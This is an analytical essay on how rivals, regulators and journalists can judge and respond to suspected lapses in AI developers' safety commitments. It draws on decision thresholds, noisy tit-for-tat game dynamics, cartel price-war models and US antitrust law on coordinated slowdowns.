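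The rule compares only two options, but an observer can often also wait for the next report. When the probability of a lapse is 84%, there is about a 52% chance that the developer will publish its next report. If it does, the probability of a lapse falls to 59%, well below the threshold. An observer who responds immediately therefore has a roughly even chance of regretting it one release later. Waiting is better if the response would be hard to undo and the delay would do little harm.

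### Why a rival, a regulator and a journalist can disagree

People who agree on how likely it is that a commitment has lapsed can still be right to act differently, because their mistakes have different consequences. If a regulator asks a developer for documents and its suspicion is wrong, it wastes some staff time, but if it doesn't ask, it could miss a serious danger. If a false alarm is a quarter as bad as a missed lapse, a 20% chance of a lapse is enough to justify asking. The same regulator should want far better evidence before imposing a fine.

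A journalist who wrongly reports that a company has abandoned a safety commitment damages the company's reputation and their own, and few readers will see the correction. Requiring at least 75% confidence before publishing that accusation seems reasonable, though that threshold would be too high for calling the company to ask about it.

Mistakes are most serious when a developer is considering lowering its own safeguards because another developer may have weakened its commitments. Suppose it counts only its own interests and thinks that lowering its safeguards needlessly would do it as much harm as missing a real change. It would then act once it was more than 50% confident that the other developer had weakened its commitments. If lowering its safeguards needlessly would also do eight times as much harm to the public as to itself, the total harm from that mistake would be nine times as large,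 and the threshold would rise to 90%. These ratios are invented, but a company that ignores harm to the public will always act on weaker evidence than it should.

### How one mistake spreads

Tit for tat, which is the Conditionally Safe strategy in the race game, responds immediately to every apparent breach. Suppose developers A and B each copy the other's last move but occasionally do the opposite by mistake. Misreading the rival's last move has the same effect. The table shows what follows each of the four possible combinations of moves.

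| A and B now | Next round, no error | Next round, if one player errs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | Safe, Safe | One Safe, one Unsafe |
| Safe, Unsafe | Unsafe, Safe | Both Safe or both Unsafe, equally likely |
| Unsafe, Safe | Safe, Unsafe | Both Safe or both Unsafe, equally likely |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | Unsafe, Unsafe | One Safe, one Unsafe |

A single error ends mutual restraint, and the players then take turns being Unsafe until one of them errs again. The second error is equally likely to make both Unsafe or both Safe.

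Errors are equally common in every state. Every error while both players are Safe leads to a mixed state, with one Safe and the other Unsafe, but only half the errors in a mixed state lead back to both being Safe. Over the long run, moves in each direction must be equally frequent, so the players spend twice as long in mixed states as they do both Safe. The same argument applies when both are Unsafe. The players are therefore both Safe a quarter of the time, both Unsafe a quarter of the time and mixed for the other half, so each player is Safe in only half of all rounds.

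Making errors rarer delays the breakdown of mutual restraint but doesn't change that long-run figure. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, restraint lasts about 50 rounds on average.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that two players who copy each other's last move but sometimes make mistakes end up with the same average score as two players who choose at random. In the standard version of the game, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The error-prone copiers average 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get if both always cooperated.

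Equal error rates are a generous assumption for AI developers, because companies may underrate their rivals' safeguards, as Williams and colleagues expect. If the players mistake Safe for Unsafe three times as often as the reverse, each plays Safe in only a quarter of rounds. If they never mistake Unsafe for Safe, both eventually play Unsafe in every round.

### Forgiveness, and how a rival can exploit it

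Players who copy each other's last move can repair most of the damage from errors by sometimes ignoring an Unsafe move. With errors in 1% of rounds, two such players play Safe about 50% of the time if they ignore no apparent Unsafe moves, about 92% if they each ignore 10% of them, and about 97% if they each ignore a third.

Too much forgiveness makes cheating worthwhile. In the standard game, a player who defects once against a cooperative partner gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). If the partner retaliates in the next round, the player loses 3 points (0 instead of 3). If the partner overlooks a third of breaches, the expected loss is two-thirds of 3, or 2 points, which equals the gain. If the partner overlooks more than a third, the player gains by cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general formula for this limit, which it credits to Molander. It lists the limit for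 these payoffs as 25%, but the formula gives one-third.

A regulator would struggle to defend forgiving breaches at random, because it would have to explain that it pursued one company's breach and ignored another's by chance. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) point out in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* that such random rules are unpopular in public policy.

Waiting for two apparent breaches in a row is easier to justify. A single error then provokes no response, and with a 1% error rate, a player makes two errors in a row starting in only about one round in 10,000. But a rival can predict the rule and exploit it by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which never triggers a response. The rival then averages 4 points a round, while its partner averages 1.5. Alarm rules that count consecutive missed reports have the same weakness, which a CUSUM tally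 largely avoids.

Some evidence suggests that people adopt patient strategies when they know mistakes happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in most versions with a one-in-eight chance that the computer would reverse a player's intended move. Where the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, players kept cooperating in 63–77% of the rounds just after a partner's first defection, compared with only 13–42% in comparable games without errors. The successful strategies in the games with errors didn't retaliate for a first defection. But these players knew the exact error rate, and nobody monitoring AI developers does.

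How forgiving to be also depends on the amount of noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tournament with a 10% error rate in which tit for tat came sixth out of 21 strategies, behind the more patient two-breach rule and two versions of a program that estimated how responsive its opponent was. But when errors are so common that a move is almost no evidence of intentions, generosity stops helping, because the other player can't reliably reward it.

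The player that made the mistake can also help restore cooperation. Yi and colleagues propose a strategy in which a player normally copies the opponent's last move but does the opposite after its own error. The player therefore cooperates in response to deserved retaliation, then returns to copying once cooperation resumes or if the opponent alone defects twice in a row. A developer could similarly admit a lapse, repair it, and keep its other safeguards in place even if a rival reacted badly. The strategy requires a player to recognise its own mistakes, which is often easier than judging somebody else's.

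### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Retaliation isn't always a sign that cooperation has failed. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when someone overproduces and when demand is weak.

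The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, every firm returns to ordinary competition for a fixed period, and then they all resume cooperating. In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of cooperative weeks, so the firms cooperate for about 40 weeks between ten-week price wars.

No firm in this model ever cheats. The firms have set the trigger and the length of the price war so that overproducing is unprofitable, and they all know this, so they know that a low price is due to weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because overproducing would become profitable if they didn't respond to low prices. A firm that limited its own production while the others competed would lose money, so every firm takes part.

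A short punishment can be enough to deter cheating, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose overproducing for a week earns a firm an extra $600,000 but raises the chance of a price war by ten percentage points, and each week of price war costs the firm $1 million. A ten-week war would deter overproducing because the expected loss is roughly $1 million, but a five-week war would not, because the expected loss is only about $500,000. A permanent war would be an even stronger deterrent, but weak demand would eventually trigger one, ending cooperation for good after 40 weeks on average.

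Green and Porter argue that price wars can help hold a cartel together, though someone who saw only the price wars might think the cartel kept collapsing. They thought their model was a good fit for the 1880s railway cartel, whose price wars Porter had studied. Likewise, a developer that relaxes its safety commitments after bad news about a rival may still be following the same strategy as before.

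The price-war model is a poor guide to how AI developers should punish each other because it leaves out the public. A railway price war hurt the railways but gave their customers cheaper transport, whereas the public bears much of the harm when AI developers relax their safeguards. The race game also leaves out the public, even in the version where Han and colleagues had the competitors share the damage from a setback.

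Lowering safeguards is also a poorly targeted punishment. It may put some competitive pressure on the rival, but it saves the punisher time and money, so outsiders can't distinguish it from opportunism. Its effects can be irreversible too, because a developer that restores its protections after ten weeks can't recover model weights stolen in the meantime. The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they start and stop punishing together. AI developers, however, have different and mostly private evidence about each other, so one company's measured response could look to its rival like an unprovoked lapse.

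A cartel that can't single out a suspected cheater has to punish all its members. Observers of AI developers can usually target the company they suspect, by naming it or demanding its records, and neither response requires any developer to become less safe.

### Five responses, from easiest to hardest to undo

The thresholds in this table come from the action rule. The losses are illustrative, and the loss from missing a real lapse is set to 1 in every case.

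| Response | What it takes to undo a mistake | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer privately | An apology | 0.1 | 9% |
| Formally request evidence | Closing the request | 0.25 | 20% |
| Publish a finding of a lapse | A correction that many readers will miss | 3 | 75% |
| Seek regulation | Amending or repealing a law | 4 | 80% |
| Lower one's own safeguards | Often impossible if harm follows | 9 | 90% |

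Asking a developer privately can quickly resolve a concern that arose from a late document or a misreading of what a commitment covers. But it also alerts a developer that has something to hide, and a reassuring answer is weak evidence unless records support it. A formal request should therefore be for something specific, such as the date managers approved a safeguard, rather than a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously.

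Observers can often publish evidence before they can justify a conclusion. They can report that a company hasn't published its last two safety reports once they have confirmed it, but saying that the company has abandoned its promise requires meeting the 75% probability threshold. Stating the probability and the assumptions behind it also makes a false alarm less damaging, because readers can see what would change the conclusion.

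Regulation is usually too slow a response to a single suspected lapse, and a law that covers every developer should have a better basis than one company's conduct. A suspected lapse can still be a good reason to seek more disclosure, particularly if observers couldn't tell whether the lapse had occurred because no one had to publish the relevant facts.

A developer needs much less evidence to strengthen its own safeguards than to lower them, since strengthening them by mistake mainly wastes some effort. The clause that lets OpenAI lower a safeguard in response to a rival's lapse requires it to "rigorously confirm" the lapse first, and Anthropic's promises about matching rivals depend on "strong evidence". It would be easier to check whether either standard had been met if the companies said what probability they meant.

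### Is a rival's lapse a reason or an excuse?

A developer that may relax its own safety commitments when a rival lapses benefits from finding a lapse. It also judges the evidence itself, much of which outsiders can't see. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how this could keep a race going even among well-meaning companies, because each may believe it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should carry on.

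The more rivals a developer has, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly appear to have broken its safety commitments. If a developer has five rivals, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly appearing to lapse in any year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 41%. A developer that uses a single rival's apparent lapse to justify its own conduct will therefore find one before long, even if all five rivals are keeping their commitments.

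When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it argued against pausing alone because a careful developer that holds back hands the lead to a less careful one. In a later essay that Felstead quotes, the company wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, American companies and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would cede the lead to China. Appeals to conscience have also had little success. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused.

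The reply is a strong argument about the speed of development but a weaker one about most safeguards. A developer that paused a training run for a year could lose its lead. Filtering dangerous requests or guarding model weights usually sets a developer back much less, and dropping those protections because a rival has done so gives criminals a second unprotected model. It is also possible to hold back alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed valuable work in 2026 without waiting for every competitor to do the same. Those delays lasted weeks, though, so they are weak evidence about whether a company could withstand a long one.

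A developer can tell a reason from an excuse by simply reversing the roles. If it wouldn't accept the same evidence as proof of its own lapse, it shouldn't use that evidence against a rival. It would help if someone outside the company applied this test before any safeguard changes, because the company will find it hard to be impartial.

### What antitrust law lets rivals ask and agree

Competitors risk breaking antitrust law if they settle these doubts by agreement among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn agreements to limit output without considering the justification. Felstead thinks a court might treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output. Even a court that weighed benefits and harms might not accept safety as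 a benefit. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that price competition would endanger the public.

A company that decides on its own to pause does not break the rules against agreements between competitors. Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a joint pause more reliable by making it harder to cheat, but they also raise the legal risk because they are good evidence that an agreement exists. In an intermediate arrangement, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible but still risky, because one company's failed test would hold back another company's product.

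Antitrust limits also apply to sharing information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares AI safety with cybersecurity, where American enforcers said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems.

| Safer to exchange | Riskier to exchange |
|---|---|
| Model vulnerabilities and signs of an attack | Capabilities of future models |
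| Malicious uses and incident reports | Release dates and conditions for deployment |
| Defensive techniques | Training investment and the pace of development |

The right-hand column includes much of what a rival would need to confirm a pause. Even privately asking a competitor when it will start its next training run could create a legal problem for both companies. It is safer for an independent evaluator or a government to examine each developer's plans and publish only whether the developer kept its promise, and for each company to then decide independently how to react.

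Agreeing to do less for safety could also be unlawful. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could count as manipulating quality. European carmakers paid about $1 billion in fines after agreeing not to exceed the legal requirements on emissions. Two AI developers who settled a dispute by jointly relaxing their safeguards might face the same accusation. Another former official, David Lawrence, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that existing law already protects them.

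On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Dario Amodei's September essay on pacing as an offer and Sam Altman's response as acceptance, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. A complaint proves nothing by itself, but a lawyer could try the same argument against any developer's published promise to slow down if its rivals do.

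*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspects that an exemption would protect the leading companies from competition. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work and has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

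A developer can also ask the department to review a planned collaboration in advance. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reports that the department has resumed giving opinions on such proposals. A favourable letter describes only what the department intends to do, so consumers and state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at a specified danger threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.
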